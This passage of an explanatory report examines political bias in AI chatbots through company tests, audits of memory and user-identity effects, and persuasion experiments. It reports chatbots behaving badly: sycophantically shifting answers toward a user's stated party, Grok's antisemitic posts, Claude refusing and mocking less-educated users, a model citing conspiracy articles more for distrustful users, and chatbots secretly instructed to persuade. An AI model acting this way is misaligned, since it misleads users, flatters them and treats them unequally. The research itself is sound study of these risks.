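Anthropic's scores are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic warns in its September card that results for older models differ from those in previous cards because of routine changes to the evaluation. Readers can compare models within one card, but the 94 percent from November 2025 and the 98.3 percent from September 2026 may not be comparable, especially since only the first was measured with a system prompt.

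OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven findings that the company considers most important for the launch's safety. They cover subjects such as cyberattacks, attempts to bypass safeguards and monitoring of the model's reasoning, but not political bias.

Companies also publish results from election safety tests that have little to do with political bias. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100 percent of a set of legitimate and harmful election requests and to 94 percent of simulated influence operations, which use fake people or content to manipulate opinion. A model could refuse to help with every such operation and still describe one party's tax plan more favorably than the other's.

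### Published system prompts and the Grok incidents

A company's test of its own model measures how the model behaves with the instructions it had during the test. The company can change those instructions overnight, as several incidents with xAI's Grok showed in 2025.

In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. On May 14, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies about unrelated subjects on X, Musk's social network. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and promised to review changes more strictly.

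Publishing Grok's prompt made the next incident easier to investigate but did not prevent it. In early July, xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted the line, a change anyone could see. The company later blamed a different set of instructions, active for 16 hours, that encouraged Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering. It said the underlying language model was not at fault, so a test of that model alone could have missed the problem.

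A published prompt also can't show what a model learned in training. When users asked Grok 4 about disputes such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that month, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering, although its system prompt had no instruction to do so. In response, xAI added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

Anthropic also publishes Claude's system prompts. By November 2025, the prompt for Claude.ai included instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to prefer neutral terms over loaded ones. Anthropic concedes that Claude may still give answers that conflict with these instructions.

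Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Claude Opus 5's prompt about US export controls. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 to comply with the controls, which the government lifted 18 days later. In the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to treat the controls like any other political topic and give a fair account without personal opinions. The prompt also refers Claude to Anthropic's own statement for more information, and suggests Anthropic's website if Claude can't search for newer developments. The instruction to be fair is reasonable, but those suggestions send users to one party in the dispute. Because the prompt is public, readers can notice this and object.

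Published prompts cover only the company's own products. Businesses that build on Claude can write different instructions and give it their own political perspective if they follow Anthropic's usage policy. So a good score for Claude.ai doesn't show how the same model will answer in another company's app.

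## Whether different users get different answers

Most of the audits and self-tests described so far measured default answers, but real users often reveal something about themselves, either in the question or in earlier conversations stored in the chatbot's memory. Researchers test whether this affects the answers by keeping the question the same and changing the user.

### When the asker names a party

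Törnberg and Schimmel tested this with the questionnaires on which their six models had leaned left. They first put 1,643 questions to each model with no introduction. They then asked 587 of those questions under six conditions, including the 500 Pew survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans most. In one condition, the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another, the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The questions and answer options stayed the same across conditions. The experiment produced 30,990 responses in total.

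The table shows how often the models' answers to the 500 survey questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The last column comes from a follow-up test on 30 very partisan questions, in which the models also had to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Introduction | Closer to Democrats (range across models) | Model guesses that the asker wants the Democratic answer (average) |
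|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

After the conservative introduction, the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. All six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, GPT-5's average answer moved from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2. GPT-4o was the only model that stayed left of center, at −0.50.

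The progressive introduction had much less effect than the conservative one. Measured by Wasserstein distance, it moved answers 0.010 closer to Democrats on average, while the conservative introduction moved them 0.081 closer to Republicans, about eight times as far. The asymmetry appeared in every model and persisted across repeated runs, but the exact ratio means little because 0.010 is so close to zero that a tiny change in it would change the ratio a lot. The contrast is smaller when measured by share of questions, with 10 to 17 points for the progressive introduction and 28 to 62 for the conservative one.

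A model might take "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. They also tried introducing the asker as a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. These introductions are hard to read as requests for role-play, yet they produced the same lopsided pattern with smaller shifts. When the asker was introduced as a university researcher auditing AI, the answers barely changed.

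### Room to move

A model that already gives mostly Democratic answers can't become much more Democratic. In the earlier minimum wage example, the model was 0.15 from the Democrats and 0.90 from the Republicans. A progressive introduction could move it at most 0.15 closer to the Democrats, but a conservative one could move it up to 0.90 closer to the Republicans. A model that adapted completely to both users would therefore seem to adapt six times as much to the conservative user.

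Törnberg and Schimmel compared this ceiling account with the idea that training has made models resist conservative users. Models that leaned further left by default tended to move further right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80) and to move less for the progressive one (r = −0.79), as the ceiling account predicts. The researchers argue that a model with a fixed left-wing ideology should have been harder to move to the right.

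The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only six models and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They would also appear if every model imitated a Republican whenever the word "Republican" appeared. All the models would then end up at roughly the same political position, so those that started furthest left would move the most.

The models' guesses about the asker suggest another reason for the asymmetry. When the asker gave no introduction, the models guessed that the person wanted the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and the Republican answer 11 percent of the time. When the researchers had the models describe the asker, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Part of the left lean in ordinary audits may therefore be sycophancy toward someone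 the models assume is an academic.

The models' assumptions about who is asking are probably not the largest part of their lean. The imagined asker's ideology averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle. The lean also persisted when the asker was introduced as a retiree or as an "ordinary American" filling in a survey. On the 30 very partisan questions, the models' average distance from Democrats was 0.26 with no introduction, 0.29 with either of these introductions, and 0.72 when the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican.

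Törnberg and Schimmel's firmest conclusion is that a score from an anonymous questionnaire is a poor guide to what a conservative user will see. They don't claim that the left lean is an artifact or that it would disappear under a neutral prompt. They doubt that anyone can write a fully neutral prompt, because any wording hints at some kind of asker. They also caution that a model's statement about what the asker wants may not reflect the process that produces its answer.

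### Loaded questions and stated identities

OpenAI's self-test and this experiment changed different things, although their results seem to conflict. OpenAI slanted the wording of the question without stating who was asking, while Törnberg and Schimmel stated who was asking and kept the question the same. OpenAI's models became less objective in response to charged liberal questions than to charged conservative ones, whereas the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested shifted more when the user was a conservative.

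A model can be sensitive to a user's political identity but not to their stated opinion, or the reverse. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote short news items on 450 policy dilemmas and asked 13 models to comment on them. One item reported that stricter air quality rules had raised both investment in renewable energy and manufacturers' costs. In some versions, the system prompt described the user as belonging to one of nine political types, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". In others, the user gave an opinion, for example that regulation hurts local businesses. Some versions included both, and some included neither.

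How much a model shifted in response to a user's opinions did not reliably predict how much it shifted in response to the user's identity. A model could therefore follow angry liberal wording more readily than angry conservative wording and still change its answers a great deal for a self-described Republican. When a user supplied both an opinion and an identity, the combined shift was usually smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

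The two tests also measure different things. OpenAI scores how far an answer is from an objective one, while Törnberg and Schimmel compare how far answers move from the default. A left-leaning model can move a long way for a Republican and end up near the center, or move slightly for a Democrat and end up further from it. Something like this happened in Törnberg and Schimmel's data. If the center is the point where a model is closer to each party on half of the questions, the models were 35 to 43 points from it after the progressive introduction and 7 to 36 points from it after the conservative one.

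Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found that language models were more likely to accept an argument from a left-leaning user than from a right-leaning one. For their paper, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, they rebuilt 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org as conversations with language models, and ran nearly 150,000 controlled conversations with simulated users.

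Left-leaning users kept their advantage when the researchers had both kinds of user defend the same position, which suggests that the advantage did not come only from the models already agreeing with the left's positions. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state is overreaching. Left-leaning users also kept their advantage when two opponents took part in the same conversation, where the model could not simply agree with whoever was present.

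This result fits OpenAI's finding better than Törnberg and Schimmel's. But it comes from four older open models, and language models played the users in the controlled conversations. The pattern also depends on training. The team trained copies of a model on matching articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia made by Musk's xAI, and found that changing the political source material could largely erase the left's advantage or reverse it.

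A conservative might therefore get conservative answers to survey questions and still find the same chatbot harder to persuade in an argument.

### Memory in real accounts

Few people state their party before asking a question, but a chatbot with memory may be able to infer it. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton University tested whether this affects real users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent political questions through each participant's own account.

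The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One question was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT, so any information it had about their politics came from their earlier use of the service.

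The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT gives a somewhat different answer every time, even to the same person, so the researchers needed the repeats to separate the effect of memory from this ordinary variation. They could measure how much answers differed within the same setting and subtract that from the difference between settings.

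The audit's scale runs from −3, which favors the Democratic side, to +3, which favors the Republican side. Suppose one user's answers score −1 and 0 with memory off, and +1 and +2 with memory on. The gaps between each answer with memory and each answer without it are 2, 1, 3 and 2, which average 2. Two answers under the same setting differ by 1, so the memory effect for this user is 2 − 1 = 1 point.

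The actual average change in slant, counting shifts in either direction, was much smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations or roughly 0.1 points. In a separate calculation that accounted for direction, memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. That is equivalent to moving one answer in twelve by a single point and leaving the rest unchanged.

ChatGPT also rarely told anyone how to vote. Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers contained an outright endorsement, and memory was on for both. The models in Convovo's study named a candidate far more often, but the study's prompt required them to name one. The Princeton team found no substantial differences in tone or sources between answers with and without memory, and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

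Individual answers can change a lot even when the average change is small. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about the Senate race and cared most about drug prices, memory moved the answer's rating from −1.5 to 0, which was both closer to the user's party and more balanced.

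Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers. Each received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones used memory. If a judge rated everything slightly too far to the left, the error would largely cancel out, because the audit compares answers to the same question. Automated judges are therefore less of a problem here than in an audit that ranks chatbots by absolute slant.

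A better reason for caution is that the researchers call their analyses preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The shift toward the user's own party was significant only at the 5 percent level, whereas the general effect of memory was significant at the 0.1 percent level. Participants also had to be willing to install an extension that sent questions through their accounts, and they could hide parts of an answer before sharing it.

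Even with memory turned off, the model often still receives the user's name, approximate location and some information about how they use the service. If those details also influence answers, the audit underestimates the total effect of personalization. The audit is good evidence that memory can produce a partisan slant in ordinary use and that the slant was small on average in this group, but the estimate of 0.10 could easily change.

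### What the chatbot knows about the user

An average effect may be small partly because a chatbot often has no information about a user's politics. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then generated explanations of political topics with and without each student's conversation history, and the students rated how well the explanations reflected their own views.

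From these histories, GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the political views of 71 percent of the students reasonably accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent. The history made explanations mirror a student's views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly. The ratings were then about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when it had not. People who discuss politics with a chatbot may therefore receive more personalized political answers than those who mostly ask it for homework help.

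Users don't have to name a party to get answers that fit their politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a small test in which ChatGPT received four statements from each of three invented users, about diversity programs, abortion, gun rights and vaccination. Its answers to eight other questions then matched the politics those statements implied.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) measured how a single remembered sentence affects the sources a model cites. Six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the midterms, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, every model could search the same ten articles, so memory could affect only which of them it used. Three articles each came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false claim or a conspiracy theory.

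The score for partisan balance covers the first three articles cited:

(right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles cited

An answer that cites two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning article scores −0.33. With no memory, the models' average scores ranged from −0.10 to −0.36. Each memory in the table is one or two sentences long, and the changes are averages across all six models.

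| Memory | Change in balance |
|---|---|
| The user is a Republican | +0.125 |
| The user is a Democrat | −0.035 (not significant) |
| The user distrusts mainstream media and suspects problems with the election | +0.123 |
| The user is a college professor | −0.04 (not significant) |
| The user is a real estate broker | −0.03 (not significant) |

For a Republican user, the shift is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one out of five answers. Of the six models, only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra individually showed a statistically significant shift. The models showed little sign of guessing a user's party from their occupation, even though professors are among the most Democratic occupational groups in the United States and real estate brokers are among the most Republican.

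Again, the Republican cue had more effect than the Democratic one. Hagar suggests that this is because the citations already leaned left and had less room to move further left. This explanation is less convincing for citations than for the questionnaires. Each question had three left-leaning articles available, so a score could fall to −1, but even the most left-leaning model averaged only −0.36. Another cause may contribute. For example, the models' default assumptions about the user may be closer to a Democrat than to a Republican.

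The memory about distrust had a more worrying effect on Claude Opus 5.5, which cited the article with the false claim or conspiracy theory in 24 percent of its answers without the memory and 54 percent with it. Across all six models, the increase was 6.3 percentage points, and OpenAI's three models never cited these articles. A model may cite an article in order to correct it, but the memory still made Opus 5.5 more likely to point a distrustful user to doubtful material.

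The Princeton audit found no substantial change in sources, perhaps because real memories seldom state a user's party as plainly as the memory Hagar used. Hagar also placed that memory directly before every question, whereas a commercial chatbot has to choose which memories to use.

### Education, language and country

Users can also get unequal answers for reasons unrelated to their party. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, preceded by a short biography of the user. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone who had little education or was not a native English speaker. Accuracy fell most for users with both characteristics.

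Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. About 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. When a less educated user came from Iran or Russia, it refused to answer questions on some subjects, including nuclear power and the September 11 attacks, but answered them for other users.

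Companies have since replaced these models, and the biographies were partly caricatures that nobody would normally type before a science question. The study still points to a risk with memory, which can supply such details without the user repeating them. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang et al., 2026) found a related problem in several newer models, which interpreted emotional situations more accurately when their memory described a socially advantaged user.

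Worse answers for less educated people are not political bias in themselves, because they don't favor a party or side. They could still have political consequences if a chatbot explained a ballot measure well to graduates and badly to everyone else.

The language of a prompt can change the political content of the answer. Researchers at American universities asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, according to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. Alali and colleagues similarly found that models tend to support the country whose language the prompt uses.

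In their May 2026 *Nature* study, the researchers trace the problem to training text that governments have influenced. If a state controls much of what appears online in a language, a model trained on that text can pick up the state's version of events without anyone at the AI company intending it. The team found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots this way, but expects them to try.

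Government restrictions may also affect people who write in English in other countries. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study of ten commercial models from companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Board made seven kinds of request as a user in Australia, including requests for a critical pamphlet, a limerick and reasons to join a protest. Claude wrote pamphlets criticizing Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them about the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or China's leader.

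The ten models were much more likely to write criticism of the government of a country such as Chile, Japan or the United States than of the governments of Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, where the law restricts such criticism. The test did not vary the user, so it does not show that models treat Thai and Australian users differently. But the refusals matter most to people with a stake in those countries, such as an exile in Brisbane who wants to organize a protest against the Chinese government.

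The Board could not determine why the models refused. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have weighed legal and commercial risks. Asking the models to praise the same leaders would help distinguish general caution from favoritism.

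## Experiments on how chatbots change political opinions

Audits show what chatbots write, but not whether it changes people's opinions. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots or conversations and compare their opinions afterward. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the conversations.

A shift that both parties share doesn't divide them, so an experiment can reveal polarization only if researchers analyze the results separately for each party, or at least for people who started on opposite sides of an issue.

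### Both parties follow a biased chatbot

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans talk with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a third group used a neutral version. Each person discussed two little-known subjects, one that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, and one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. Participants rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after the discussions.

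The table compares each biased chatbot with the neutral one. The numbers are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, and a positive number means a shift in the conservative direction. A coefficient b multiplies the odds of a more conservative shift by eᵇ, so a coefficient of 0.98 multiplies them by about 2.7.

| Side that usually supports the subject | Chatbot | Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans |
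|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Liberal | −0.85 | −0.79 |
| Conservatives | Conservative | +0.98 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Liberals | Liberal | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Liberals | Conservative | +1.44 | +1.42 |

Neither Democrats nor Republicans moved significantly away from a chatbot that took the other side, so there was no sign of backlash. In two of the four rows, both parties moved about equally far in the same direction. When the conservative chatbot discussed conservative subjects, only Democrats moved significantly, probably because most Republicans already agreed with it. That shift would bring the parties closer together.

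On liberal subjects, the liberal chatbot made no difference compared with the neutral version, because the neutral version had already moved participants from both parties to the left, even without partisan instructions. The researchers had not expected this.

In a second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among four services and asked the chatbot for feedback. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5 points. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6 points.

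These are large shifts, but the experiment's design made them easy to produce. The topics were obscure, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be partisan and measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

An older experiment better reflects the lean of an ordinary chatbot, because nobody told the models to support a candidate. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 935 people in the United States exchange five messages with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 before the 2024 presidential election. The Democratic nominee's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead alone doesn't show whether some Republicans softened, which would narrow the gap between the parties, or wavering Democrats became firmer.

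*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the best source on how far a conversation with a chatbot set up to persuade can move people's opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which were instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants who talked with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 moved 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had no such conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

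Most of chatbots' persuasive power seems to come from the amount of information they provide. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Adapting the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, so having information about a user's politics does not necessarily make a chatbot much better at changing them.

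### A persuasive chatbot in ordinary use

In those experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for whatever they like. They built a service resembling ChatGPT, with web search, voice input and a phone version, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment, which ran from August to September 2026.

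The political issue was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The team chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about work, money and AI. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

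| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a five-point scale | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 points | 1 percentage point (not significant) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 points | 21 percentage points |

The hidden campaign failed partly because basic income rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4 percent of the treated group's conversations, and 40 percent of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. A campaign on immigration or abortion would have had even fewer opportunities, since immigration accounted for 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion for 0.04 percent.

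Rarity doesn't explain everything, however. The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people the argument reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may have mattered too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the other group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier.

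Even this restrained campaign made users in the treated group slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing more users.

Neither 0.034 nor 0.36 is a good estimate of the effect of an ordinary political lean. A chatbot's built-in lean can appear whenever a user asks a political question, without the chatbot steering the conversation toward politics, and it can affect many issues at once. But an answer that only emphasizes one side's reasons is weaker than a sustained attempt to persuade.

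Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller but more relevant test on the same platform. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favorable view of social media or a balanced account of its benefits and harms. The favorable version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further in favor of social media than the balanced version did. This is one of the few direct comparisons between slanted and balanced answers from a current chatbot, although social media is a less partisan subject than taxes or abortion.

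In the experiment, the hidden chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it drew supporters and opponents of basic income slightly closer together. A chatbot with a partisan bias, such as one that always leaned left, would instead push both groups in the same direction.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

A sycophantic chatbot gives people on opposite sides different arguments, so it could push them apart. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o in the first experiment. The chatbot was told to affirm the user's opinion in one group, told to challenge it in another, and given no instructions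 in a third. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while challenging ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable versions and considered them unbiased, but saw the challenging versions as very biased. This suggests that users are poor judges of bias in chatbots that agree with them.

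In the third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, some chatbots supplied facts on the user's side and others only validated the user. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The slant of the information had a strong effect on opinions, and a highly sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. A company could therefore remove the compliments from its chatbot's answers and still leave the slanted information, which has more influence on opinions.

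But the agreeable chatbots in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues had been instructed to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in those experiments had no effect on political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment suggests that ordinary sycophancy can even accompany convergence.

In one experiment, 1,510 Americans each made decisions in ten of 30 tasks. Most tasks were about money, such as how much to invest or share with a stranger, but one measured support for a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10 percent inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking with an ordinary one, or after talking with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

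The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had been leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. The extra-sycophantic chatbot reduced this convergence but did not leave people significantly further apart than those who used no chatbot. Of 249 researchers the team surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that AI advice would drive people apart.

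A likely reason is that even a biased conversation contained some useful information. On average, 62 of every 100 arguments from the ordinary chatbot supported what the user already thought, but the other 38 may have included something the user had missed. Users may also have learned to discount a chatbot's agreement. This is consistent with the finding that people who used AI at least once a week converged more than those who used it less. The simulated users in the theoretical models of sycophancy did worse because they either took the chatbot's evidence at face value or had no other source.

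Participants also became more confident in their decisions after talking with the ordinary chatbot. In tasks with a right answer, their accuracy also rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Disputes about values have no right answer to check that confidence against, and two people can move slightly closer together while both become more confident in their own views.

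The two studies' findings on what users want also seem to conflict, but the studies made different comparisons. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an ordinary chatbot even more sycophantic made it less useful and less enjoyable. People may like some agreement but find too much of it unhelpful.

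It is uncertain how far the convergence would extend to partisan politics. The convergence was similar in tasks with a right answer and in matters of preference, which suggests it was not limited to arithmetic. But none of the tasks asked people to go against their party, and choices such as how much to invest in a fund are not tied to people's identity. Rathje and colleagues provide better evidence on partisan issues. They show that a chatbot can harden opinions if someone instructs it to agree, but not that unmodified chatbots do so.

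Sycophancy might also affect how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict with another person. These conflicts were private, but if people reacted the same way to political ones, a chatbot could increase hostility between the parties without changing anyone's policy opinions.

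### Distrust, warnings and knowledge of AI

A chatbot could also divide people by losing one side's trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether accusations of bias have this effect. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for citizens. They instructed the chatbot to persuade participants of the consensus among economists without making anything up.

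Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their party. Others also read about political donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that would annoy their party, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. All the information was true, but the researchers chose what to show based on each reader's party.

| What people read first | Drop in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
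|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| Training data is skewed against your party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the information about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The warnings weakened the chatbot's influence, but people in both parties still moved toward the economists' position. The warnings affected the two parties about equally. Conversation transcripts showed that people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

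Participants from each party read that the chatbot was biased against their side, so the experiment did not produce a partisan gap. Real accusations are less evenly balanced. Even among people who had not read an accusation, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. If only Republicans heard the stronger accusation and both parties otherwise responded as the average participant did, agreement with an economic misconception would fall by 0.86 points among Republicans and 1.20 among Democrats. Both groups would be better informed, but if they started at the same level of agreement, they would end up 0.34 points apart.

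The same resistance is useful when a chatbot tries to mislead people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) builds on earlier findings, including a study of voters by Lin and colleagues, that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short warning before talking with a chatbot that argued against their opinion. It said that developers or others can instruct language models to persuade people and that answers may be selective. One experiment used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy, and the other used Grok 4.5 to discuss 15 political questions.

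The warning reduced persuasion by 48 percent. The evidence was weaker in one of the two experiments, the one with Grok, where the effect of the general warning just missed statistical significance. The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people exactly which position the chatbot would argue for worked no better than the general warning, so a website could show everyone the same general warning. Trust in AI overall did not fall significantly.

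In the study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, a warning that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them had virtually no effect on persuasion. A warning that a chatbot may have been told to manipulate the reader is more alarming, which may explain the difference in results. The chatbots also had different aims, since one was correcting misconceptions and the other argued against whatever the person believed.

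A warning that makes people resist every argument would help protect them against a slanted answer about the minimum wage, but it would also make them less likely to accept a correct one. Orchinik and Rand call for research on warnings that would help people tell slanted answers from correct ones.

Recognizing a chatbot's bias during a conversation may not protect people from its influence. In the experiment with the liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5, 54 percent of the people who had a biased chatbot correctly identified it as biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between how much their opinions shifted and how much the opinions of people who hadn't noticed did. The groups were small, and people who are already resisting an argument may be more likely to notice its slant, so this doesn't show that awareness is useless. But it suggests that expecting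 users to notice the bias is a weak defense of a biased chatbot.

The same experiment offers limited evidence that knowledge of AI protects people. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people tended to change their opinions less, but the result was clear only for Democrats discussing conservative subjects. The experiment did not assign this knowledge at random, and people who report it may also differ from others in education, confidence or interest in politics. The evidence for warnings is stronger because they were assigned at random.

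Knowing the subject may help people resist a chatbot's influence more than knowing the technology does. In the experiment on ranked-choice voting, people who had encountered that voting system before were less susceptible to both slanted information and sycophancy. People who assumed that machines are objective were more susceptible to the slanted information. Surprisingly, people with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible to it, so "trust in AI" is too broad a measure to predict who will be misled.

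### Correcting false beliefs and reducing hostility

Accurate chatbots can correct false beliefs through the same influence that makes biased ones worrying. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34 percent of the participants who had read no warning gave up their economic misconception entirely. The chatbot persuaded both Democrats and Republicans, so it brought them closer to agreeing on the facts.

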